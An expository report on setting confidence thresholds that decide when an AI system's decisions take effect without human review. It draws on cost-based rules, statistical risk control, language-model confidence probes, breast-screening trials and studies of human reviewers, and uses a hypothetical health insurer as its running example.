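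The score needs to be most accurate near the threshold and can be less exact elsewhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a review costs a fifth as much as an error, so the threshold is 0.8. The system acts alone whether a case's true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so the score doesn't have to distinguish between them.

The insurer's reviewers aren't perfect. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) presents a version of Chow's rule for this situation, which compares the system's expected loss with the reviewer's expected loss plus the cost of asking. The insurer can get the same comparison from the review formula used earlier to decide which decisions need a person. It sets the net gain to zero and solves for p, the chance that the system is wrong:

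**p = (c + w + f·L) / ((d + f)·L)**

For the insurer, p is 35 divided by 1,220, which is the break-even error rate of about 2.9% found earlier. With these reviewers, the system should therefore act alone when its score is above about 97.1%. The same calculation for a cheaper kind of claim gives much lower thresholds:

| Loss from a wrong decision | Threshold with a perfect reviewer | Threshold with the insurer's reviewers |
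|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 99.25% | 97.1% |
| $100 | 85% | 73.8% |

Worse reviewers justify more automation because review is worth less when it misses errors and adds new ones. The system itself is no safer. A decision with a score of 98% still has a 2% chance of costing $2,000, an expected loss of $40. The insurer might do better to improve its reviewers than to accept the lower threshold.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* shows that reviewers raise accuracy only if they are right more often than the system on the cases they receive, which may be much harder than average. In the paper's simulation, the river program was right on 93.05% of the days it handed over. Reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

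One system may need several thresholds because its mistakes have different costs. In the river example, missing a day when the water is too warm costs as much as 100 reviews, and a false alarm costs as much as three. With perfect reviewers, the program should act on a prediction of safe water only if its chance of error is below 1%, but on a prediction of warm water if the chance is below 33%. Similarly, if a wrongful approval cost the insurer $500 and a wrongful refusal cost a patient $5,000, the thresholds would be 97% for approvals and 99.7% for refusals. (In California a medical professional would have to decide the refusals whatever the score.)

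Groups of cases may also need different thresholds because the same score can correspond to different levels of accuracy in each group. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If a score of 0.98 means 98% accuracy for most of the insurer's patients but 92% for those who live alone, a single threshold lets through too many errors for the second group. Hendrickx and colleagues note that extra thresholds require more data. Recalibrating the score for each group is another solution, but it also requires enough cases from each.

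A confidence estimate that ranks errors better overall can still lead to worse decisions near the threshold. In the river study, an estimate that combined six kinds of signal ranked errors slightly better than the program's own confidence (AUROC 0.889 against 0.869). But using it sent 44% of days to reviewers instead of 31% and led to a higher loss, equivalent to 0.567 reviews a day against 0.416. The estimate had to be accurate at error rates as low as 1%, and its developers had only 1,195 days of data to fit it.

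Organisations that can't quantify the harm from errors can set a target instead. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) describe two such targets in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*. An organisation can fix the highest acceptable error rate among automated decisions and automate as many as possible, or it can fix the share to automate and minimise the error rate. The paper proves that the best strategy, whether an organisation uses either target or quantifies the harm, is to rank the outputs by expected loss and accept those below a cutoff.

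The cutoffs can differ a lot, though. Suppose the insurer wants no more than 1% of its automated decisions to be wrong. It could automate 8,000 requests with an error rate of 0.5% and another 400 with an error rate of 10%, and the overall rate would be about 0.95%. The insurer would meet its target, but about 40 of those 400 requests would be decided wrongly. Chow's rule would send all 400 to a reviewer.

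### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A threshold that worked on past cases may have worked partly by luck. Alves and Vermeersch tested this by choosing thresholds on nine-tenths of their answers and trying them on the rest. One of their text classifiers, with its threshold set for 97% accuracy, reached only 94.2% on the remaining tenth, so it let through nearly twice as many errors as intended.

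Risk-control methods add a safety margin to allow for this. In *COIN* (2025), the developer scores a set of cases with known answers. For each possible threshold, the developer counts the errors among the cases that score above it and calculates an upper limit for the true error rate. The method then picks the threshold that automates the most cases while keeping the upper limit below the target.

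Suppose the insurer scores 2,000 newly checked requests and wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its automated decisions are wrong:

| Threshold | Requests above it | Errors among them | Observed error rate | Upper limit if the insurer tests only this threshold | Upper limit if it tests ten thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 1,200 | 9 | 0.75% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.98 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.40% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
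| 0.99 | 800 | 1 | 0.13% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

All three thresholds meet the target on the sample, but 0.97 fails once the insurer allows for chance. The last column is stricter because someone who tries ten thresholds has ten chances to find one that looks good by luck. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) therefore divides the permitted risk of a mistake among all the thresholds tested. For the insurer, this lowers the permitted risk from 5% to 0.5% per threshold, and only 0.99 passes. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a related method called Learn-Then-Test, which starts from the hypothesis that a threshold's error rate is too high and accepts the threshold only if the data provide enough evidence to reject that hypothesis.

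Conformal methods reach a guarantee by ranking. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) describes a simple version. Suppose the insurer has 999 checked requests and will accept at most a 1% chance that the next decision is both wrong and automated. Counting the next request, there are 1,000, and 1% of that is 10. The insurer lists the wrong decisions from the highest score to the lowest and uses the tenth score as its threshold. Only decisions that score above the threshold take effect automatically.

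This works because the next request is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000. A wrong decision on it gets through without human review only if it is one of the ten wrong decisions with the highest scores, and the chance of that is at most 10 in 1,000. If the insurer had only 50 checked requests, 1% of 51 would be less than one, and the rule would send every request to a person.

The 1% in this guarantee is a share of all requests, including those that people review. If only 20% of requests take effect automatically, as many as 5% of those could be wrong. An insurer that wants to limit the error rate among automated decisions needs a method designed for that. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) develops one, with an extra reserve because the threshold comes from the same sample.

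All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. In the conformal method, the old and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. That assumption fails if the insurer sets its threshold in summer and many more patients arrive with pneumonia in winter. The guarantees also require the known answers for the cases used to set the threshold to be right.

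The guarantee covers one version of the system, as an approval at the release gate does. In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge*, it applies to the process that produces, checks and selects an answer, as long as no part of that process changes. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) likewise sets a threshold for a fixed model and deployment setting, then reuses that threshold.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies to the average error rate over many cases, so the rate for patients who live alone could still be above 1%.

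### Six kinds of score on one small model

Alves and Vermeersch compared how much work different scores would let an organisation automate. They had Gemma 2, a small open language model from Google with about 2 billion parameters, answer questions from two public collections. In SQuAD, each question comes with a passage that contains the answer. TruthfulQA questions are multiple choice, and the wrong options are common misconceptions.

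They trained their scores on about 88,000 questions and tested them on another 10,705, of which 98.5% came from SQuAD. A program marked each answer by comparing it with reference answers and counted 81% as right.

Their probe is a formula with 2,305 adjustable numbers that takes as input the model's internal state after the last token of the answer. Fitting it took less than two minutes once they had recorded those states. They also trained three classifiers that used only the text of the passage, question and answer. The other four scores, which needed no training on these questions, came from token probabilities, the model's stated confidence, the same model acting as a judge, and Laya, a model built to return a probability for a yes-or-no question.

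For each score, they looked for the threshold that automated the most answers while keeping the automated ones at a target accuracy. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the score and the share of answers that were right, before any rescaling.

| Score | AUROC | Calibration error | Automated at 90% accuracy | Automated at 95% | Automated at 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 0.88 | 0.22 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
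| Text classifiers (three) | 0.80 | 0.23 to 0.30 | 73.1% to 75.2% | 9.0% to 22.7% | 2.8% to 4.6% |
| Token probabilities | 0.80 | 0.11 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Laya | 0.74 | 0.07 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Same model as judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At the 95% target, the probe automated 62.1% of the answers, and no other method automated more than 22.7%. The model's stated confidence automated none, although its calibration error was among the lowest. The stated scores stayed close to the average accuracy, much like score A at the insurer, and took only eight values across all the answers. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin* found a similar problem on mathematics questions. Stated confidence was coarse, so accuracy moved in steps as the threshold changed, while a probe allowed finer control.

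The probe's raw scores were too low. It reached 95% accuracy at a threshold of 0.53, so an organisation that set the threshold at 0.95 to get 95% accuracy would have automated far fewer answers than it could have. Rescaling the scores cut the calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing their ranking.

The text classifiers and the token probabilities did nearly as well as the probe at the 90% accuracy target but much worse at 95%, because some of their highest-scoring answers were wrong. AUROC doesn't show this difference because it averages over every threshold. If 81% of the answers are right, a perfect ranking would automate about 85% of all answers at the 95% target, so even the probe was well short of the best possible result.

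If an organisation had 10,000 such cases, the probe would let 6,210 take effect without review, including about 310 errors. The other 3,790 would go to reviewers, and 43% of them, or about 1,630, would be wrong, compared with about 19% in a random sample of the same size. Reviewing only these cases would save reviewers a lot of time, but the accuracy of the final answers would still depend on how good the reviewers are. With the insurer's catch rate and false override rate, about 980 of the 10,000 final answers would be wrong, compared with about 860 if people reviewed everything. Most of the 980 would be errors that people reviewed but didn't catch.

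The insurer could not use the 95% target unchanged. Its system already gets 96% of decisions right without a gate, and its costs justify automating a decision only if the score is above 97.1%.

Alves and Vermeersch then tried the scores on 8,724 questions from six other collections, including biomedical questions and school textbooks. The model got only 65% of these right. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the accuracy of the answers the probe accepted fell from 95% to 88%, so the error rate more than doubled. When they chose a new threshold for the new questions, the probe could automate 20.7% of them at the 95% accuracy target, and no other method could automate more than 0.4%. The 20.7% is a best case, because they chose the threshold on the same answers they used to measure it.

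The probe still ranked answers fairly well on these questions, with its AUROC falling only from 0.88 to 0.83. Its coverage fell much further because the model made more mistakes and the scores shifted, and the study can't separate the two effects. An organisation that moves a system to a new kind of case should therefore expect to need a new threshold, even if the score still seems to work.

The study's main limitation is that it used one small model. That model produced both the stated confidence and the judge's scores, so the results don't show how well a much larger model could judge answers. Alves and Vermeersch left out agreement across samples because of its cost. Nearly all of the main test involved finding an answer in a passage, which is easier to mark than deciding whether a patient needs more care. The judge scored slightly higher than the probe on the 164 TruthfulQA questions,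 but that was too few to tell which was better.

They also didn't calculate the kind of guarantee that risk-control methods provide, though the probe reached its accuracy targets on answers they hadn't used to choose the threshold. Both authors work for Egen AI, the AI consulting company that paid for the study. They haven't published their code, but the data and models are public, and they describe the method in enough detail for others to repeat it.

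## Whether a confidence score may replace human approval

When a decision's confidence score is above the threshold, the decision takes effect without human approval. This can save reviewers a lot of work. But if the insurer's system wrongly refuses a patient's care with a score of 0.99, nobody reads the file before the refusal goes out.

### The case for relying on the score

People can't give every decision proper attention. Alves and Vermeersch point out that an organisation without a gate either lets every error take effect or can decide only as many cases as its reviewers can read. A confidence threshold directs reviewers to the decisions most likely to be wrong.

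Suppose the hypothetical insurer has a confidence score that divides its requests into 8,000 safer ones, with an error rate of 1.5%, and 2,000 riskier ones, with an error rate of 14%. Its reviewers still catch 60% of errors and wrongly change 1% of correct decisions.

| Who gets reviewed | Errors released unread | Errors reviewers miss | Errors reviewers add | Wrong decisions a month | Hours of review |
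|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Everyone | 0 | 160 | 96 | 256 | 1,000 |
| Only the 2,000 riskier requests | 120 | 112 | 17 | 249 | 200 |

Reviewing a fifth of the requests leaves slightly fewer wrong decisions than reviewing them all. Among the safer requests, reviewers would correct 72 errors but create 79, so not reviewing those requests is better for patients as a group.

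A threshold also applies the same rule to every case, while reviewers differ from one another and get tired. A request that scores 0.94 goes to a reviewer on Friday evening just as it would on Monday morning. Auditors can test a threshold in a way they can't test a reviewer's judgment, by applying it to last year's requests, counting the errors it would have released, and repeating the count with a different threshold.

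### What the MASAI trial found

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's national breast-screening programme, provides strong evidence that a score can direct people's attention well. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, a commercial AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that roughly a tenth would fall at each level. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

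*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* reports that the radiologists could see the score and, for mammograms scoring 8 or more, marks on suspicious areas. They made every final decision. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide whether to read mammograms from the AI group or the comparison group.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the number of cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main result, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and that were diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one.

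| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
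| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. The interval-cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, and the top of the range was an 18% increase, so AI-supported reading passed. The trial didn't prove that AI support reduces interval cancers, because the range includes no difference and a small increase.

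The trial tested the sorting and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also took place at one reading centre with mostly experienced radiologists. Lång and colleagues warned that radiologists could come to rely too heavily on the AI.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI. The trial therefore supports using a score to remove a second reader from most cases, which is a smaller step than removing the only reader.

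### A risk score is not a confidence score

MASAI's score ranked mammograms by how likely they were to show cancer, whereas a confidence score rates how likely the system's answer is to be correct. The two scores can lead to opposite decisions when the danger is rare, as Lång and colleagues' figures for the first 39,996 women in the AI group show. The last column is calculated as if the system had answered "no cancer" for everyone, and it counts only cancers found at screening.

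| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | How often "no cancer" would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 99.98% |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 99.5% |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 92.8% |

(The system failed to score the other 306 women.) If a clinic used the last column as a confidence score and set the threshold at 0.90, it would release all three groups and miss all 244 cancers. The confidence would be accurate, since "no cancer" is the right answer for about 93% of the women in the highest group. But women with a risk score of 10 have a one in 14 chance of cancer, so two radiologists should look at their mammograms.

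### Confident errors pass unseen

A confidence threshold can't stop an error that scores above it. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images and state their own confidence. On one difficult set of questions, confidence stayed high although only 22% of the answers were right. Extra training improved the stated confidence. After that training, 92.8% of the answers one model sent for review at a low threshold were wrong, so reviewers would waste little time. But these wrong answers were only 29.2% of the model's errors, and the rest would have passed without review.

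Average measures of calibration can hide this problem. *Trust, or Don't Predict* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that misclassifies cancerous tumours with 99% confidence but has a low overall calibration error. The paper proposes a measure that adds points for confident correct answers and subtracts them for confident wrong ones.

A test of the Laya model shows that a carefully planned gate can still let too many errors through. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) examines a version that answers fixed questions about invoices, customer service, security alerts and the work of AI agents. Nandakishore wrote down the analysis plan before choosing any thresholds and followed it even when it led to worse results. The target was for no more than 10% of decisions above the threshold to be wrong. The study tested both the released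 model and a copy that Nandakishore retrained.

| | Released model | Retrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Error rate on the cases used to choose it | 9.2% | 8.7% |
| Error rate on new cases | 14.0% | 10.3% |
| Share of new decisions accepted | 67% | 58% |

The retrained copy missed the target by a small margin that could be due to chance, but the released model clearly missed it. The confidence score was still useful, since 86% of the decisions the released model's gate accepted were right, compared with 76% of all decisions.

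Nandakishore's plan failed mainly because it used the same 1,000 decisions to rescale the scores and to choose the threshold. The rescaling method fitted those decisions too closely, so the error rate looked lower than it was. A simpler method that adjusted a single number would have produced an error rate of 10.0% on new cases. Choosing the threshold by the upper confidence limit, as risk-control methods do, would have given 10.1%. Both figures come from analysis done after the results were known.

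The released model's gate accepted 177 decisions about security alerts, and 26 of them were wrong. In one, the model rated an incident's severity as 3 with a confidence of 1.0, but the answer key listed it as 4. No threshold could have stopped that decision, because 1.0 is the highest possible score.

The best reply is that human approval also lets errors through. The insurer's reviewers miss 40% of them, and an organisation can at least count a score's confident errors on checked cases before relying on it. It has to use cases that played no part in setting up the score, and count the errors separately for each kind of decision. The overall error rate was 14.0%, but the rate was 14.7% for security alerts and 8.6% for invoices.

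### Scores can fail when the cases change

Confidence scores often give no warning of unfamiliar cases, which is when an organisation most needs one. *VX-One* (2026) tested software that sorts possible attacks on computer networks, leaving one kind of attack out of the training data each time. In one dataset, the software's typical confidence was at least 0.999 for five of the seven kinds left out. No single threshold worked across the different settings.

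*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found something similar with models that analyse satellite images. It measured how far their confidence scores fell short of a perfect ranking, and this gap rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 on altered ones. The models gave wrong answers with high confidence, so reviewing the least confident cases would have missed many of the new errors.

In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) argues that ordinary confidence gates handle structural uncertainty much better than contextual uncertainty. Structural uncertainty comes from having too little data, as when a new patient has few records. Contextual uncertainty comes from changes that the data don't capture, such as a new treatment or a change in what patients want.

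According to the theorem in the title, raising the threshold never makes the accepted decisions less accurate if, for every band of scores, decisions in the band are no more accurate on average than those above it. If this fails for even one band, some increase in the threshold will make the accepted decisions less accurate.

For example, suppose 95 of 100 decisions scoring between 0.8 and 0.9 are right, but only 90 of 100 scoring above 0.9 are. With a threshold of 0.8, the accepted decisions are 92.5% accurate. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes the more accurate half and lowers accuracy to 90%.

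Doku tested the idea on 10,000 hospital stays, using a program that assigned each patient to one of 12 courses of care. An insurer might use such a program to sort requests for prior authorization.

| Threshold | Share of cases accepted | Accuracy of accepted cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

Accuracy rose at every step, as the theorem requires, but the gate would save the insurer very little work. To reach 98.6% accuracy, the insurer would have to review more than 99% of cases. The 98.6% figure is based on about 90 patients, too few to rule out an error rate of 5%.

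The failure appeared in a collection of 100,000 film ratings. Doku based the confidence score on how many earlier ratings the system had for each user and film. For users new to the system, leaving out the least confident quarter of predictions cut the typical error from 1.057 stars to 1.012. On later ratings from people whose tastes might have changed, the same method raised the error from 1.027 to 1.035. A long rating history produced a high confidence score even though the preferences it recorded could be out of date.

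Updating the thresholds with recent ratings didn't help, because it left the order of the scores unchanged. A different score, based on how much five separately trained models disagreed, cut the error from 1.024 to 1.001. The differences are small, and most of the evidence for the failure comes from this one collection. Still, an organisation can use the distinction to examine its own errors before it relies on a gate.

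Missing data can also make a confidence gate fail. When Nandakishore removed the main conversation from customer-service cases, Laya's accuracy fell from 80% to 33%. Its average confidence fell by only 0.11, far too little to reflect the loss of accuracy.

Defenders of thresholds can reply that a cautious threshold leaves room for mild changes. *CARE* (2026) set thresholds to limit omissions in AI summaries of medical records, then applied them to different collections of records. In 19 of 20 trials the results stayed within the 15% target, and in the other they reached 15.5%. Results on the original records had been well below the target, which left a margin. However, the statistical guarantee no longer applied to the new collections, and *CARE* recommends a new threshold for each new setting.

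Developers can also improve the score. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, note that most earlier methods assume the cases won't change, and propose scores that ranked errors more reliably under moderate changes. It is also useful to have a separate warning when the cases change. Rabanser and Papernot suggest statistical tests that compare incoming cases with the original ones, which can detect a change even when the model's confidence stays high. But nobody knows how many decisions the change has affected until people have checked some of the new cases.

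### An average doesn't protect each group

A gate that meets its target overall can still fail for one group of cases. *RadAnnotate* (2026) tested a system that labels findings in radiology reports and found that different kinds of finding needed different thresholds. For findings the reports described as uncertain, no threshold gave acceptable results. An organisation that used one threshold for everything would have released these labels along with the better ones.

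A separate guarantee for each group solves this problem but requires more data. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a system that is wrong on 5% of the decisions it releases. Its users want to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%. They need 179 checked decisions to have an 80% chance of showing this. To do so for fifty groups at once, they need 450 in each group, or 22,500 in total.

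If a group is too small, the organisation can combine it with a similar group. Priye and colleagues found that choosing the combinations carefully let a system release more decisions than making the groups equal in size. But combining groups can hide differences between them. If the insurer merged patients who live alone with those who live with a healthy partner, the average could be acceptable even if the results for patients who live alone were poor. It is safer for people to keep deciding cases from any important group that lacks its own evidence.

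Neither a guarantee about a group nor human approval protects every individual in the group. But a reviewer can notice something unusual about one patient and ask the doctor for more information, which is a strong reason to keep the reviewer when individual circumstances matter a great deal.

### The score leaves out the cost of a mistake

A confidence score of 0.98 means the same chance of error for a knee scan as for a ventilator, even though an error with the ventilator could do more harm. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) therefore counted answers from 34 models that were wrong, had a confidence of at least 0.80, and were labeled high-risk or unsafe. Giving the models carefully chosen medical evidence reduced these failures more than the other conditions tested, including when the researchers used different confidence thresholds.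 Better evidence may therefore improve safety more than a stricter threshold would.

Setting the threshold from costs, as Chow's rule does, answers much of this objection, but costs vary within each kind of decision. Two patients may both face a refusal of nursing care with a score of 0.99, while one has a daughter at home and the other has nobody. Unless the costs the insurer assigns reflect that difference, the gate will treat the two refusals alike.

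### The system supplies its own check

If a model produces both the answer and the confidence score, the same gap in its knowledge can affect both. This is a reason to train the score on checked answers, which worked much better in Alves and Vermeersch's test than asking the model how sure it was.

The data used for calibration must also be separate from the training data. Nandakishore recalibrated the retrained copy of Laya in two ways, first using cases outside its training data and then using decisions from that data. The calibration error on new cases was 0.024 with the first method and 0.087 with the second. The model was fitted too closely to its training cases, so its confidence on them was a poor guide to its confidence elsewhere.

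An answer key can have the same weakness. Laya's test cases were synthetic, and their answers came from another AI model that Laya had also been trained to imitate. The test's publishers compared that model's answers with other samples from the same model and found that the two matched only 73.5% of the time. In one case the model had overlooked a duplicate invoice. A confidence score calibrated to such answers would predict how likely Laya is to agree with the other model, even when that model is wrong.

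MASAI had a better standard, because doctors confirmed the cancers by examining tissue. An insurer could similarly ask independent doctors to work out the right decision from the full medical record. A score trained on their answers would still depend on the records the system receives. If a hospital forgets to send a page, the score can't reflect what was on it, but a reviewer can call the hospital and ask.

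### High thresholds need more cases than most organisations have

A test of n cases with no errors rules out only error rates above about 3/n, so showing that fewer than 0.3% of automated refusals are wrong takes about 1,000 error-free examples. All of them must score above the threshold, because examples below it give no direct evidence about the decisions the gate releases.

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tried to certify gates with an error limit of 5%, using between 60 and 350 checked answers. With so few answers, a gate could pass only if its observed error rate was below about 2% to 3%. In most runs, the methods that used only ordinary cases found no acceptable threshold. On changed cases, they released none of one model's answers and 1.4% of another's. An organisation using these gates would still need people to make nearly every decision.

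The number of checked decisions needed grows fastest when the true error rate is close to the limit. In Priye and colleagues' example with fifty groups and a limit of 10%, raising the true rate from 5% to 9% increases the number needed in each group from 450 to 13,407. An organisation should therefore look for a system with an error rate well below the limit, because collecting enough evidence for one that barely meets it may be impractical.

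An organisation that requires thousands of test cases before it trusts a confidence score should also measure how many errors its human reviewers catch. If it has never measured this, keeping the reviewers doesn't prove that the process is safe. It should still keep human approval for serious and irreversible decisions while it tests both, because removing the reviewer exposes patients to a risk that nobody has measured.

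### Three uses of a score

These objections matter more for some uses than for others.

**Sending more cases to people.** *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A mammogram whose risk score passed a preset level went to a meeting of radiologists even if neither reader had flagged it, but the AI couldn't remove a case from the meeting.

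In such an arrangement, every case still gets its usual review even if the score is wrong. Confident errors, unfamiliar cases and small groups therefore reduce the benefit without removing existing protection. The main drawbacks are false alarms, which take up reviewers' time, and the risk that reviewers relax when the AI hasn't flagged a case. Hiding the score until reviewers have given their own opinion, as ScreenTrustCAD did, reduces that risk. An organisation can reasonably start with this arrangement on modest evidence.

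**Releasing single decisions within a validated limit.** All six objections apply, because an error above the threshold takes effect. The evidence from breast screening is encouraging but incomplete. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* reports a 2020 simulation that released the lowest-scoring mammograms without a radiologist reading them. Releasing the lowest 60% would have missed none of the cancers that screening found, releasing 70% would have missed 0.3%, and releasing 80% would have missed 2.6%.

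MASAI's figures are similar. Women with scores of 1 to 7 made up 76% of the AI group in the safety analysis and had six of the group's 244 cancers, or 2.5%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* adds that in ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with a range of 0.93 to 1.04. But radiologists also read the mammograms in both trials, so these results don't show what would happen if a clinic sent women home on the AI's result alone.

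A score can reasonably take the place of approval for one kind of decision if the organisation meets these conditions:

- Independent testers have checked the decisions above the threshold, using recent local cases with reliable answers.
- The upper confidence limit on the error rate meets the target, both overall and for the groups that matter.
- The target reflects what a mistake costs the people affected.
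- A separate check sends unfamiliar or incomplete cases to a person.
- Someone can notice and repair most mistakes before they do lasting harm.

The insurer might meet these conditions for approving routine knee scans. It would struggle to meet the last condition when deciding whether to end nursing care, and California law would prohibit automatic refusals regardless of the evidence.

Showing that a system is ready to deploy is the weakest use of a confidence score, because the score comes from the version that someone has to approve. If the insurer's system averages 0.98 confidence over a month of requests, that is its own estimate of how well it did. *VX-One* found confidence of 0.999 on attacks the software had never encountered. Scores can also be too low. The released Laya model had an average confidence of 0.55 and an accuracy of 0.77 before Nandakishore recalibrated it.

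Confidence scores can contribute to a release decision once testers have compared them with known answers. Testers could use Doku's theorem to set one criterion, by dividing the scores into bands and checking against those answers that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. The approver still has to consider whether the test cases resemble the intended use.

### Checking the confident cases

If reviewers see only the cases below the threshold, the organisation never learns how many of the decisions accepted above it are wrong. Nandakishore recommends auditing the accepted decisions and treating the error target as an estimate to monitor. The simplest way to audit them is to send reviewers a random sample.

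Suppose the insurer releases 8,000 requests a month and reviews 500 of them at random. This takes 50 hours and costs $5,000 in staff time, compared with $80,000 for reviewing all 8,000. If reviewers find five errors, the observed error rate is 1%. But these reviewers catch only 60% of errors, so the true rate is probably nearer 1.7%. A second, slower review of some of the sampled files would test that correction.

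A purely random sample may contain too few people from a small group. If an eighth of the released requests come from patients who live alone, a sample of 500 will include only about 62 of them. The insurer can sample this group more heavily and adjust for that when it calculates the overall rate. It should do the same for refusals and other decisions where a mistake is especially harmful.

Audits take time to reveal a problem. The insurer samples about 117 requests a week. Suppose its auditors find every error in the sample, and it raises an alarm when they find five or more in a week. At the usual error rate of 1.5%, it would get a false alarm about once every 30 weeks. If the rate jumped to 6%, it would have about an 83% chance of raising the alarm in the first week, but by the end of that week the system would already have released about 112 wrong decisions.

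The insurer can prevent some of that harm by selecting the sample before the decisions take effect, so reviewers can correct the errors they find. It should also decide in advance who will respond to an alarm and how. The safest response is to send all decisions of the affected kind to reviewers until someone has found the cause and tested a new threshold.

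## Building a human review that catches errors

The invented insurer's reviewers catch 60% of the errors that reach them. A real organisation has to measure its own reviewers' catch rate, and may be able to raise it by changing how they work.

### What people add to an AI system

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI performed separately and together. On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. (A standard deviation measures how widely results spread around their average.) But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI.

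That shortfall matters to an organisation planning a decision gate, because the organisation could instead let the AI decide alone and save the cost of review. In over 95% of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as in a decision gate.

The results depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding people made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One group of researchers used the same experimental design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks, and got opposite results:

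| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to distrust the AI. If so, the insurer should test reviewers on files without the system's proposals before hiring them to check those proposals. The system gets 96% of all requests right, which few doctors may match, but only 86% of the 2,000 riskier ones, so a doctor has a better chance of improving on it there.

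The combinations did worst on decisions, where people choose among fixed options, as an insurer's reviewers do. On these tasks, they scored 0.27 standard deviations below the better performer. On tasks such as writing or making images, they scored 0.19 standard deviations above it, although that gain could be due to chance.

Better models haven't removed the problem. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but again did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so the evidence for the shortfall comes from a small part of the data. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

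Both analyses average over very different experiments, so neither can predict how a particular gate will perform. They also mostly measure overall performance. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they stop the most harmful errors.

### Automation bias among professionals

People trained to be critical of AI can still be misled by its mistakes. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. They could look at ChatGPT's recommendations, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. Half the doctors had access to unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of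 the six cases.

The doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That difference is averaged over all the cases, including the three with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the cases that contained them.

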